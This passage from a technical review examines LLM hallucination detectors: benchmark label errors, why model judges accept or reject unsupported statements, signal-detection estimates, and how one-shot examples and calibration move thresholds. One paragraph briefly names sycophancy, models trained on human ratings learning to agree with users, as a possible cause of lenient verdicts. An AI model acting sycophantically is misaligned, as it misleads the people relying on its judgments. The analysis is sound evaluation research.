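Most of GPT-5 Mini's apparent misses on QAGS-C were real, but more than half of those on SummEval were not. This may be because a SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three expert annotators gave it full marks, so a lower score from one expert gets it labelled "hallucinated".

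Nearly all the apparent false alarms were real hallucinations, 16 in QAGS-C and 56 in the SummEval sample. Correcting their labels also affects recall, because it increases the number of hallucinations a detector should have found. GPT-5 Mini originally found 100 of 122 hallucinated summaries in QAGS-C, or 82%. Removing only the six summaries wrongly labelled as hallucinated would raise its recall to 86%. Also adding the 16 overlooked hallucinations, of which it had flagged 10, brings recall to 83%. Gemini had flagged 15 of the 16, and its recall rises from 89% to 94% after both corrections. If SummEval's unreviewed conflicts resemble the first 100, GPT-5 Mini's recall there would rise by seven or eight percentage points from about 70%.

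The procedure favored the models. The adjudicators saw the models' explanations and used their own definitions of hallucination. When they could not agree, the case was decided by a vote among five labels, two of which came from the models under test. The procedure also could not find hallucinations that were missing from both the original label and the two models' answers.

An earlier study, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), had two experts review disputed cases without seeing the original label or the models' verdict. In samples of 160 items from each of four datasets, 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. A little under half of the disagreements between models and labels were label errors, so experts find many such errors even when no model explanation can persuade them. Zero-shot GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% with the corrected labels. A small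 DeBERTa model trained on the same datasets fell from 76% to 73%, probably because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes. The experts didn't review cases where the models agreed with the labels, so GPT-4's gain may be somewhat too high.

### The missed spans in SHAM-Bench

SHAM-Bench (Huang and Lane, October 2026) has the most supposed labeling errors and the weakest check of them. It puts 6,461 responses from six human-annotated collections into one format, with a question, a source text, the response and the spans marked as hallucinated. The responses include summaries, translations, biographies, descriptions of structured data, and answers to questions with and without documents. Where a task had no source text, GPT-5 retrieved one.

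The labels vary in quality. Each collection had its own annotators and guidelines, and Huang and Lane did not check the labels. About 41% of the benchmark comes from RAGTruth, whose labels omit many hallucinations. Another 11.5% comes from FaithBench, a collection of summaries in which *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) identifies several doubtful labels. In one case, the source reports that Turkey says a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary changes to "Syrian airspace". The annotators marked this as a hallucination, but *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* treats the correct label as depending on what "its" refers to. Most readers would probably agree with the annotators.

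GPT-5-mini, prompted with its reasoning mode on, entirely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked spans. GPT-5.4 then sorted these by cause.

| Cause assigned by GPT-5.4 | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labeling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

Removing the spans GPT-5.4 judged to be labeling errors would raise the share of spans at least partly found from 74.9% to about 89% if it were right about all of them, and to about 81% if it were right about only half.

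There are good reasons to expect less than the full gain. "Labeling error" here includes modest inferences from the source, duplicate spans, and fragments of a hallucination that the detector had marked elsewhere. Whether some of these count as errors depends on how hallucination is defined, not on whether the annotators made a mistake. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini. If both models tend to accept the same subtle exaggeration, GPT-5.4 will classify GPT-5-mini's miss as a labeling error. No person verified the categories, and Huang and Lane call the shares approximate. Nor did anyone apply the same test to the spans GPT-5-mini found, or look for unmarked hallucinations.

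### How far to discount the recall figures

Wrong labels account for a larger share of a good detector's apparent misses than of a poor one's. A benchmark has a fixed number of wrong labels, so their share grows as the detector makes fewer real misses.

The low scores on AuthenHallu, the set of real chatbot conversations, are therefore mostly not due to labelling errors. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, corrections and removals reduced the number of statements labeled unsupported by about a fifth. If a fifth of AuthenHallu's 251 hallucination labels were also wrong or debatable, and all of them were among a model's misses (the assumption most favorable to the model), dropping them would raise Llama-3.3-70B's recall from 46% to 57% and Mistral-7B's from 28% to 35%. The models would still miss 43% and 65% of the hallucinated answers, respectively.

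For stronger models with a measured recall of 70% to 90%, the human-reviewed results support correcting recall upward by roughly one to eight points. The 14 points implied by GPT-5.4's sorting are better treated as an upper limit. On RAGTruth the correction could well be downward, because the original labels leave out so many hallucinations.

Precision may need a larger correction than recall, at least for summaries. A zero-shot detector that appears to flag too much may be finding errors that the annotators overlooked. In the tests on code, however, the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so overlooked errors are unlikely to explain most of Nemotron-3-Ultra's false alarms.

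## Why do models accept unsupported statements?

Correcting the labels removes some apparent misses but leaves many real ones. Researchers have proposed four main causes for these: a tendency to approve, reliance on the model's own knowledge instead of the source, instructions that don't define "supported", and overconfidence after instruction tuning. Much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as grading quiz answers, and may not fully apply to hallucination detection. Some of it also suggests the opposite tendency, because many models reject too many statements.

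### A leaning towards approval

A detector that leans towards approval accepts a statement unless something is plainly wrong with it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this leaning in models judging feedback on student code. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models.

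Most of the 14 judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their accuracy could still be high, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Taking a majority vote of the judges didn't help, as it caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

The items judged were programming advice rather than factual claims. To reject bad advice, a judge must work out what the program does, what the student meant it to do, and whether the suggested change would help. Of the 453 invalid items, 91 referred to code that did not exist in the student's program, which is close to making an unsupported statement. The other 362 were incorrect suggestions, so the low recall mostly concerns a different and probably harder task than detecting unsupported statements.

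*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar leaning with simpler material. The judges compared answers to 400 trivia questions with reference answers and output "correct" or "incorrect". Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise outputs "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>, which they call its leniency bias. A judge with no leaning would have a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.5. The last two columns below follow from their estimates. The share of wrong answers accepted is (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>, and the share of right answers rejected is (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>+</sub>).

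| Judge | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>+</sub> | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Most judges were biased towards "correct", but the better ones had fewer doubtful cases that this bias could affect. JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, was biased towards "incorrect". It accepted the fewest wrong answers in this table and rejected a quarter of the right ones.

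Neither study establishes what causes the leaning. One possible cause is sycophancy, which models can learn when developers train them on human ratings and agreeing with the user earns a better rating. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from "truth-bias", a default assumption that statements are honest, and cites earlier measurements of truth-bias rates of 67% to 99% in early models. Sycophancy doesn't fully explain a detector's misses, because the user usually hasn't given an opinion on the statement.

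### Knowledge that displaces the source

A model can also accept an unsupported statement because it judges whether the statement is true, when the prompt asks whether the source supports it. The sentence about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes in the museum example is true but unsupported, so a model that makes this mistake would accept it. This can happen even if the model has no general tendency to approve statements.

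*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. One item says that Iceland is made up of a series of volcanoes. If the reference is changed to "glaciers", a judge should accept "glaciers" and reject "volcanoes", because the task is to compare the answer with the reference. Lee and colleagues kept only replacements that their judges considered false, so that every swap conflicted with what the judges had learned.

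They tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. Accuracy dropped most on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. With the original references, every judge was at least 92% accurate on these questions. The table shows the errors of five judges with the swapped references, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Accepted the true answer against the reference (miss) | Rejected the answer that matched the reference (false alarm) |
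|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 1.2% |

The judges used their own knowledge in different ways. GPT-4o mostly behaved as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true, so it rejected nearly everything. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B behaved as if either was enough, and Llama-3.3-70B often replaced the reference with its own answer. A detector that works like Qwen-3-4B would accept true but unsupported statements. One that works like GPT-4o would flag them, along with supported statements it believed to be false.

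Several follow-up tests support the explanation. Accuracy barely fell when the new reference was an answer the judge had given to the question. It fell more when the people swapped in were famous than when they were obscure, and more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues also read 50 cases in which asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the written reasoning used the model's own knowledge in place of the reference. In one, the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the right answer was Shere Khan, then rejected the answer even though it matched the reference exactly.

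Larger models were not reliably better. Accuracy fell more for Qwen-2.5-32B than for Qwen-2.5-7B, which may be because a larger model has more knowledge of its own to weigh against the reference. GPT-5's accuracy on SciQ fell by only 2.3 points, which shows that the problem is avoidable.

The swapped references are a severe test because they contradict the true answer. Usually, when a true statement is unsupported, the source just doesn't mention it. The swapped references are also often absurd, so a sensible reader might suspect a mistake. With plausible false references, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 22 points instead of 49.

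An older experiment is closer to the case where the source neither supports nor contradicts a statement. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) gave models a premise and a hypothesis and asked whether the second follows from the first. The experimenters then replaced each premise with a random one, so that "yes" was always wrong. The models still answered "yes" more often when they recognized the hypothesis as a known fact. Those models are now old, but Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to leave true additions unflagged, described above, looks like the same behavior in a recent model.

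### An instruction that leaves "supported" undefined

Some apparent misses occur because the prompt doesn't define what counts as support. The model may then accept a reasonable inference, a rounded number or a well-known fact that the annotators marked as unsupported.

Published prompts differ on this point. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses a prompt with a score from 1 to 5 and describes a grounded summary as one that reflects the source "without introducing unsupported claims". The Nobel Prize sentence breaks that rule. Under the prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), a response is unfaithful only if it contradicts the context, or goes beyond it when the task implies that the response must be based on the context. For other tasks, the model may use its own knowledge, "even if unverifiable". The Nobel Prize sentence would therefore be a fault in a summary but might be fine in an answer to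 an open question.

The second prompt also omits a condition. Read literally, it makes every summary unfaithful, because summarizing implies that the response must be based on the context. The writers surely meant only summaries that go beyond the context, but a judge has to guess that.

Thakur and colleagues counted an answer to a trivia question as wrong if it gave only part of the required information. For a question about the five Tudor monarchs, "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" was wrong because the last three names lack their numbers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of these incomplete ones. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%. Many people would accept the Tudor answer too, so some of the models' apparent leniency comes from a different standard for what counts as correct.

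Telling a model what standard to apply helps only partly. GPT-5.4 raised far fewer false alarms when Valjakka and colleagues changed the question, which shows that a strong model can follow a change of criterion. When Thakur and colleagues gave judges more detailed guidelines, the best ones improved slightly, but the others agreed with people less, perhaps because they could not follow so many instructions at once. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference, which reduced its drop on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Because that instruction was explicit, vague wording alone can't explain the large drop that remained.

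### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning makes a model useful as a detector, but it can also make the model's certainty a less reliable sign that it is right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The study selected factual questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, reworded the prompts in natural ways, and collected the cases where the model then answered wrongly. One of its measures of certainty was the probability that the model assigned to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer.

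In the base version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of these hallucinations had a certainty of 0.5 or more. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a certainty of 0.9 or more.

This result concerns models answering questions, not checking statements. It matters most for detectors that use the certainty of the model that wrote the text. If such a detector flagged every answer with a certainty below 0.5, it would miss about 20% of the base model's hallucinations in this sample. To miss no more than that with the tuned model, it would have to flag every answer below about 0.9, including any correct ones.

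However, a higher threshold may be enough. Simhi and colleagues also chose, for each model, the threshold that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On one set of questions, the share of hallucinations above the threshold was 39.6% for base Mistral and 28.7% for the tuned version. On another set, tuning raised it from 17.6% to 22.4%. Tuning raised the certainty of the wrong answers but didn't consistently make them harder to separate from the right ones.

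When a model judges statements from a prompt, overconfidence can make it as confident in a wrong "supported" verdict as in a correct one. Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a person would then miss these errors. But overconfidence doesn't favor "supported" over "unsupported", so it can't by itself explain why a model would accept too many unsupported statements.

### Models that lean towards "false"

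Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, found that models leaned toward rejecting statements rather than approving them in a task much closer to hallucination detection. They took 2,290 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage containing the facts needed to answer it. From each question they made two statements, one giving the right answer and one the wrong answer, and asked models whether each was true according to the passage. Judging either statement requires the same knowledge, so a model with no leaning should make about as many errors on one kind as on the other.

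| Model | False statements accepted (misses) | True statements rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 26% |

Song and colleagues call the judging of true statements as false the "false negative problem", because they treat "true" as the positive class. For a hallucination detector, the same error is a false positive, because the positive class is "hallucination".

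One of their questions is whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected both the statement that the answer is "no" and the statement that it is "yes". The models were more confident when they wrongly answered "false" than when they wrongly answered "true". GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was very confident in them. Overconfidence can therefore accompany false alarms as easily as misses.

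The leaning was weaker on an easier set of questions and stronger on questions that the model had answered wrongly without the passage. The second result fits the evidence that models tend not to follow a source that contradicts their own answers.

A more recent experiment suggests the same. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two language models judged about 3,300 claims each. They rarely accepted lies, and they rejected every true new fact that came without a source. They also rejected 70% and 60% of legitimate updates that came with a source, although the prompt said that the source was correct. The models rejected the true but unsupported claims probably because they had no memory of those facts.

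Several differences between the studies could explain why models accept too much in some and reject too much in others. One is the task, which may determine what a model does when it is unsure. A model judging programming feedback looks for a mistake and approves the feedback if it finds none, while a model judging statements about a passage looks for support and rejects the statement if it finds none. Hard cases would then lead to missed errors in the first task and false alarms in the second. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-turbo flagged far too much on RAGTruth even though it was told to look for errors.

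The form of the answer also matters. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models the same questions in two forms, once with "yes" or "no" as the choices and once with two fuller answers. For each form, they subtracted accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" from accuracy on those whose answer is "no". The difference was consistently larger with "yes" or "no" choices, so part of the leaning toward "no" came from the form of the answer rather than the models' knowledge. The leaning was strongest on questions where the models lacked the relevant knowledge.

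Models also differ under identical conditions. Llama-2-70B and JudgeLM-7B showed opposite biases on the same trivia answers, and GPT-4o and Qwen-3-4B made opposite errors when given the same swapped references.

Newer models are still sensitive to such details. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added irrelevant cues to pairs of responses and counted how often judges changed which response they preferred. Averaged over twelve tests, the median for five 2026 models was 9.7 changed verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Comparing two responses is a different task from checking support, but these results give no reason to expect a leaning measured with one prompt to hold for another.

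### Telling the causes apart

A low recall figure is compatible with all of these causes. Separating them takes tests that change one thing at a time.

AUROC is one way to measure how well a detector tells supported statements from unsupported ones, separately from how readily it flags them, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. A detector with high AUROC and low recall can tell the statements apart, but its threshold for flagging them is too high. If AUROC is low too, moving the threshold won't help much.

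When a detector gives only verdicts, signal detection theory offers an estimate. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it to study refusals of unsafe requests, but the formulas work for any yes-or-no decision:

- d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)
- c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. The value of c is positive when a model leans towards leaving statements unflagged and negative when it leans towards flagging them. The table applies the formulas to results given above. Its first row treats the limits that Jain and colleagues give for most of their judges as one judge's exact scores.

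| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, programming feedback | 25% | 4% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming feedback | 53.5% | 16.2% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4, statements about a passage | 82% | 26% | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, statements about a passage | 78% | 47% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B, statements about a passage | 73% | 57% | 0.5 | −0.4 |

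Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as much invalid feedback as the typical judge, but its d′ is the same. By this estimate, it was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid and only flagged feedback on less evidence. The judges therefore do lean toward approval, but they also have trouble telling the two kinds of feedback apart. With a d′ of 1.1, a judge that lowered its threshold far enough to catch 90% of the invalid feedback would also flag nearly 60% of the valid feedback.

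The estimate assumes that the evidence for both kinds of item follows bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. Graded scores are better where available, but how researchers obtain them matters. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, would move only the threshold. Over 168,000 trials with three models, changing the temperature affected both the threshold and the models' ability to discriminate.

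Reversing a question shows whether a model is answering it or just favouring one reply. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reversed questions about legal texts, including some about whether one text follows from another. In the neutral form, the model chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". In two other forms, it was asked whether it agreed, or whether it disagreed, that the first option was right, and it answered "yes" or "no". The table gives the share of English questions on which each model rejected the first option, calculated from the published counts.

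| Model | Neutral choice | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 57% |

The counts don't support Braun's conclusion that the models lean towards the word "no" regardless of its meaning. A "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the first option, so a leaning towards "no" would make the last column lower than the neutral one, but it is higher for all five models. Braun compares the "no" replies to the reversed question with rejections in the neutral form, although the two have opposite meanings.

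The counts fit a different explanation. Both yes-or-no forms made the models more likely to reject the first option, and four of the five also tended to agree with whatever the question suggested. GPT-4o rejected the option about equally often with both forms, so its bias seems to relate to the option's content rather than to the word "yes" or "no". Braun used only one wording per form and found no clear pattern in German or Polish, so the result may not apply far beyond these prompts.

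Researchers can isolate the effect of a model's prior knowledge by using invented facts. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) took 50 simple questions, each with a one-sentence text that answers it. They made one version whose texts contradict the facts and another about people and things that do not exist. GPT-3.5 scored below 70% when the text contradicted the facts but almost perfectly when it was about invented things. Since the model could answer from sentences like these, its prior knowledge must have caused most of the errors.

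The same method would work for a detector. One could replace Marie Curie in the museum leaflet with an invented scientist and ask again about the two Nobel Prizes. If the detector now flags the statement, it had been relying on information about Curie from its training. If it still accepts the statement, one could add to the prompt that a statement needs support from the leaflet even if it is true. If the detector then flags the statement, that would suggest the original instruction was too vague.

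Tests with invented facts also exposed a failure that none of the four causes covers. Basmov and colleagues changed sentences such as "Zorg is a stew" into "If Zorg were a stew" and asked what Zorg is. The changed text doesn't answer the question, but the models often answered it anyway. They had no prior knowledge of Zorg, so they must have misread a condition as a fact. A detector that makes this mistake would accept a statement that the source only supposes to be true.

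## How can one example change precision and recall?

One worked example can change how readily a detector flags statements, or how well it tells supported statements from unsupported ones. A detector that simply flags more statements finds more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. If the detector learns from the example what "unsupported" means, it can find more hallucinations and raise fewer false alarms. Very few studies compare zero-shot with one-shot detection and report both precision and recall, so most of what is known about how this works comes from related classification tasks.

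### A lower threshold or better evidence

A model's odds of flagging a statement are the probability it gives to "unsupported" divided by the probability it gives to "supported". For a statement x and a prompt C, the logarithm of these odds has two parts:

log-odds of flagging x = e(x, C) + b(C)

Here e is the evidence against the statement x, as measured by the model, and b is the model's label bias, which is the same for every statement under that prompt. The model flags x when e + b > 0, or equivalently when e > −b, so −b is the decision threshold.

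Suppose the Nobel Prize statement from the museum example has an e of 1 and the zero-shot prompt has a b of −1.5. The log-odds are −0.5, which is a 38% probability of "unsupported", so the model doesn't flag the statement. If an example raises b to −0.5, the log-odds become 0.5, the probability becomes 62%, and the model flags the statement. The example adds no information about Marie Curie or the leaflet, and it also raises the log-odds of every other statement by 1.

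The effect on precision and recall depends on how much the values of e for supported and unsupported statements overlap. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 statements, 100 are unsupported. Within each group, e follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0 for supported statements and 1 for unsupported ones.

| Case | Found, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
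|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, threshold 1.5 | 31 | 60 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Example lowers the threshold to 0.5 | 69 | 278 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Example raises the unsupported average to 2 | 69 | 60 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Recall rises by the same amount in both one-shot cases, so readers can't tell which one occurred if a paper reports only recall. When the threshold shifts, F1 barely changes even though false alarms more than quadruple.

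A real example may change both e and b, and it may help with only some statements. The Dover example in the one-shot prompt, a true but unsupported statement, should raise e for the Nobel Prize statement but do little for a plain contradiction. The split between e and b is also partly a convention, because adding the same amount to e for every statement is the same as adding it to b. Only a change that increases the difference in e between the two groups of statements counts as better evidence.

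Instructions can also shift the threshold for flagging errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested judges on texts with planted errors. With a prompt aimed at omissions, the judge caught 11 percentage points more of them, but it also flagged 50% of clean texts, up from 20%, and became worse at finding contradictions and hallucinations. An example showing one kind of error might similarly make a detector better at finding that kind and worse at finding others.

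An example may also add little when the instruction is already good. The change of criterion tested by Valjakka and colleagues, described earlier, also improved GPT-5-mini's agreement with the human labels on every dataset. Rewriting the old prompt in the new prompt's structure, without the new criterion, made no detectable difference, and lengthening the new prompt did not consistently help. A fair test of an example therefore starts from a prompt that already states the right criterion.

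### How the example's label affects the next answer

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied why the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, varied so much with the examples in its prompt. They found three biases:

- Majority-label bias favors the answer that appears most often among the examples.
- Recency bias favors answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, a small version of GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive.
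- Common-token bias favors answer words that are frequent in the training text. In a topic test with equally common categories, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

In a one-shot prompt, the only label is both the most frequent and the most recent, so the first two biases both favor it. According to Zhao and colleagues, one-shot accuracy can fall below zero-shot accuracy because the model often just repeats the example's label. On the topic test, the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

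That fall does not always occur. Averaged over five random choices of example, the small version lost accuracy on four of six classification tasks, while the version with 175 billion parameters gained accuracy on all six.

If a detector has the same bias, an "unsupported" example will make it flag more often and a "supported" example will make it flag less often. An example picked at random from real data in which 10% of cases are unsupported will be a "supported" one nine times out of ten, so it could lower recall even if it is correct and clearly written.

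Zhao and colleagues also found that the three biases mostly shift the model's probabilities without destroying the information in them. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 classified far too many reviews as positive at the usual threshold of 50%. Raising the threshold to 68% gave 94% accuracy, so the problem was in b, not e, in the formula above.

Newer work suggests that the label's effect also depends on how surprising it is to the model. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, measured surprise as −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's correct label before the label is shown. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has 2.30. They added different examples to otherwise fixed prompts for four two-answer tasks. The more surprising an example's label was, the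 more the model's later answers shifted towards that label.

A detector that tends to accept true but unsupported statements would presumably find the Dover example surprising. By this account, the example should lower the detector's threshold more than an obvious contradiction would, in addition to anything the detector learns from it about the task.

However, Tan and colleagues observed an "anti-recency bias", in which adding an example moved predictions, on average, away from that example's label. The effect weakened as the number of examples grew. Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite bias in GPT-3, so the direction in which one example shifts a current model's predictions needs to be measured for that model.

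### Correcting the bias afterwards

If an example mainly moves b, someone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate b and remove it. Contextual calibration, a method from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the instruction and the example but replaces the item being judged with an empty input such as "N/A". A model without label bias should give both answers equal probability for this input. Any difference estimates the bias, and dividing the real item's probabilities by those for the empty input corrects for it.

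Suppose a detector gives "supported" a probability of 0.70 for an empty input.

| | "Supported" | "Unsupported" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real statement, before calibration | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real statement, divided by the first row | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| The same, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The verdict changes from "supported" to "unsupported". The statement's log-odds are −0.41, and the estimate of b is log(0.30/0.70), or −0.85. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.44, which is above 0. The detector now flags any statement it gives at least a 30% probability of being unsupported, instead of 50%.

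Contextual calibration raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. One example had lowered the small version's accuracy on four tasks, and calibration raised one-shot accuracy above the original zero-shot level on three of them. On the fourth, CB, which tests whether one text follows from another, calibrated one-shot accuracy was still lower, at 33.0% compared with 44.6% for zero-shot. Of the four tasks, CB is the most similar to checking a statement against a source.

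Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, offer a reason for such failures. An empty input has to carry no evidence, but in a task that compares two texts, "N/A" in both places looks like a match. The correction would treat that match as a bias towards "supported" and push real statements too far towards "unsupported". This explanation may be incomplete, because Zhou and colleagues describe their corrected scores on one such task as leaning the other way, towards a match. Replacing only the statement with "N/A" doesn't solve the problem for a hallucination detector either, because no source supports the statement "N/A" and a good detector should flag it.

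The subject matter of the texts can also bias a model's answers. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J random words from a collection of tweets and asked whether the text was hateful or neutral. The model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, but had no preference when the words were random English. Their domain-context calibration replaces the "N/A" used in contextual calibration with random words from the texts under test, and averages the model's answers over 20 such strings. On three collections of tweets, with no examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's macro F1 from 56.0 to 65.9, while contextual calibration lowered it to 30.9.

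Batch calibration estimates bias as the average score over a batch of real items, without any artificial input. This puts the threshold at the average log-odds. The table gives one-shot accuracy on two tasks similar to checking a source. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE, it decides whether one text follows from another. The PaLM 2 results come from Zhou and colleagues and the Qwen results from Tan and colleagues.

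| Model and task | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, QNLI | 64.7% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 87.9% |
| PaLM 2-S, RTE | 80.9% | 79.8% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, RTE | 75.1% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI | 72.5% | 60.6% | not tested | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RTE | 69.3% | 71.8% | not tested | 71.8% |

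In at least one experiment, Zhou and colleagues count one example per class as one "shot", so their one-shot prompts may contain two examples.

Moving the threshold raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy on QNLI by 23 points, from 64.7%, without changing the model or the prompt or adding information about any item. Anyone who saw only the uncalibrated score would have concluded that the model was poor at the task.

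Batch calibration tends to make the detector flag about half of the batch, which suits a test in which both answers are equally common but works poorly when hallucinations are rare. In the worked example above, with 100 unsupported statements among 1,000, the average score is 0.1. Setting the threshold at that average would catch 82 hallucinations but raise 414 false alarms, for a precision of 0.16. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that uses labeled data to set the strength of the correction, but with such data it is simpler to try several thresholds and keep the one with the best balance of errors.

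Tan and colleagues train a small network to predict the bias from the surprise of each example. With one example per prompt, their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over eight tasks from 70.8% to 76.2%, compared with 72.0% for batch calibration. The network needs labeled training data.

Calibration helped less in a test outside language tasks. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had two models flag faults in computer logs, half of which contained a fault. They called a setup degenerate if it flagged less than 15% or more than 85% of the logs. Of 24 setups, most of them with examples in the prompt, 11 were degenerate before calibration, 10 after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration. Some of the models' errors evidently had causes that a fixed correction to b doesn't address.

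### Swapping the label in a judge's prompt

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) reports the closest test of how an example's label affects a judge. A model answered questions about videos, and Llama-3.1-8B judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. The paper compares prompts containing one example labeled "Yes" (the answer matches) with prompts containing one example labeled "No".

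| Test set | Answers accepted, "Yes" example | Answers accepted, "No" example |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 61.0% | 55.9% |
| MSVD-QA | 78.4% | 71.0% |

A "Yes" example made the judge accept more answers and so flag fewer, which is consistent with majority-label bias. The evidence is thin, however, because each figure averages only two examples, and on NExT-QA one "Yes" example led to slightly less acceptance than one "No" example. The model that wrote the answers also saw the example, so part of the gap may come from differences in the answers. The one-shot results don't include precision or recall.

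The choice of example mattered more than its label. With one example in the prompt, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five examples, compared with about 55% without an example. A researcher who tested only the example with the highest rate would report a gain of 16 points from one-shot prompting, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points and was not statistically significant.

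Ahmad and colleagues counted the judge's errors only for prompts with four examples, using the same 200 answers per test set throughout. Human annotators labeled the answers, and a language model settled their disagreements. On NExT-QA, increasing the number of "Yes" labels among the four examples from one to three cut the judge's recall of wrong answers from 62% to 24% and its false-positive rate from 27% to 6%. Precision rose from 64% to 75%. By the signal-detection formula given earlier, d′ fell only from 0.9 to 0.8, so almost all of the change came from a higher threshold for flagging answers. The two sets of examples also had different mixes of question types, which could explain some of the change.

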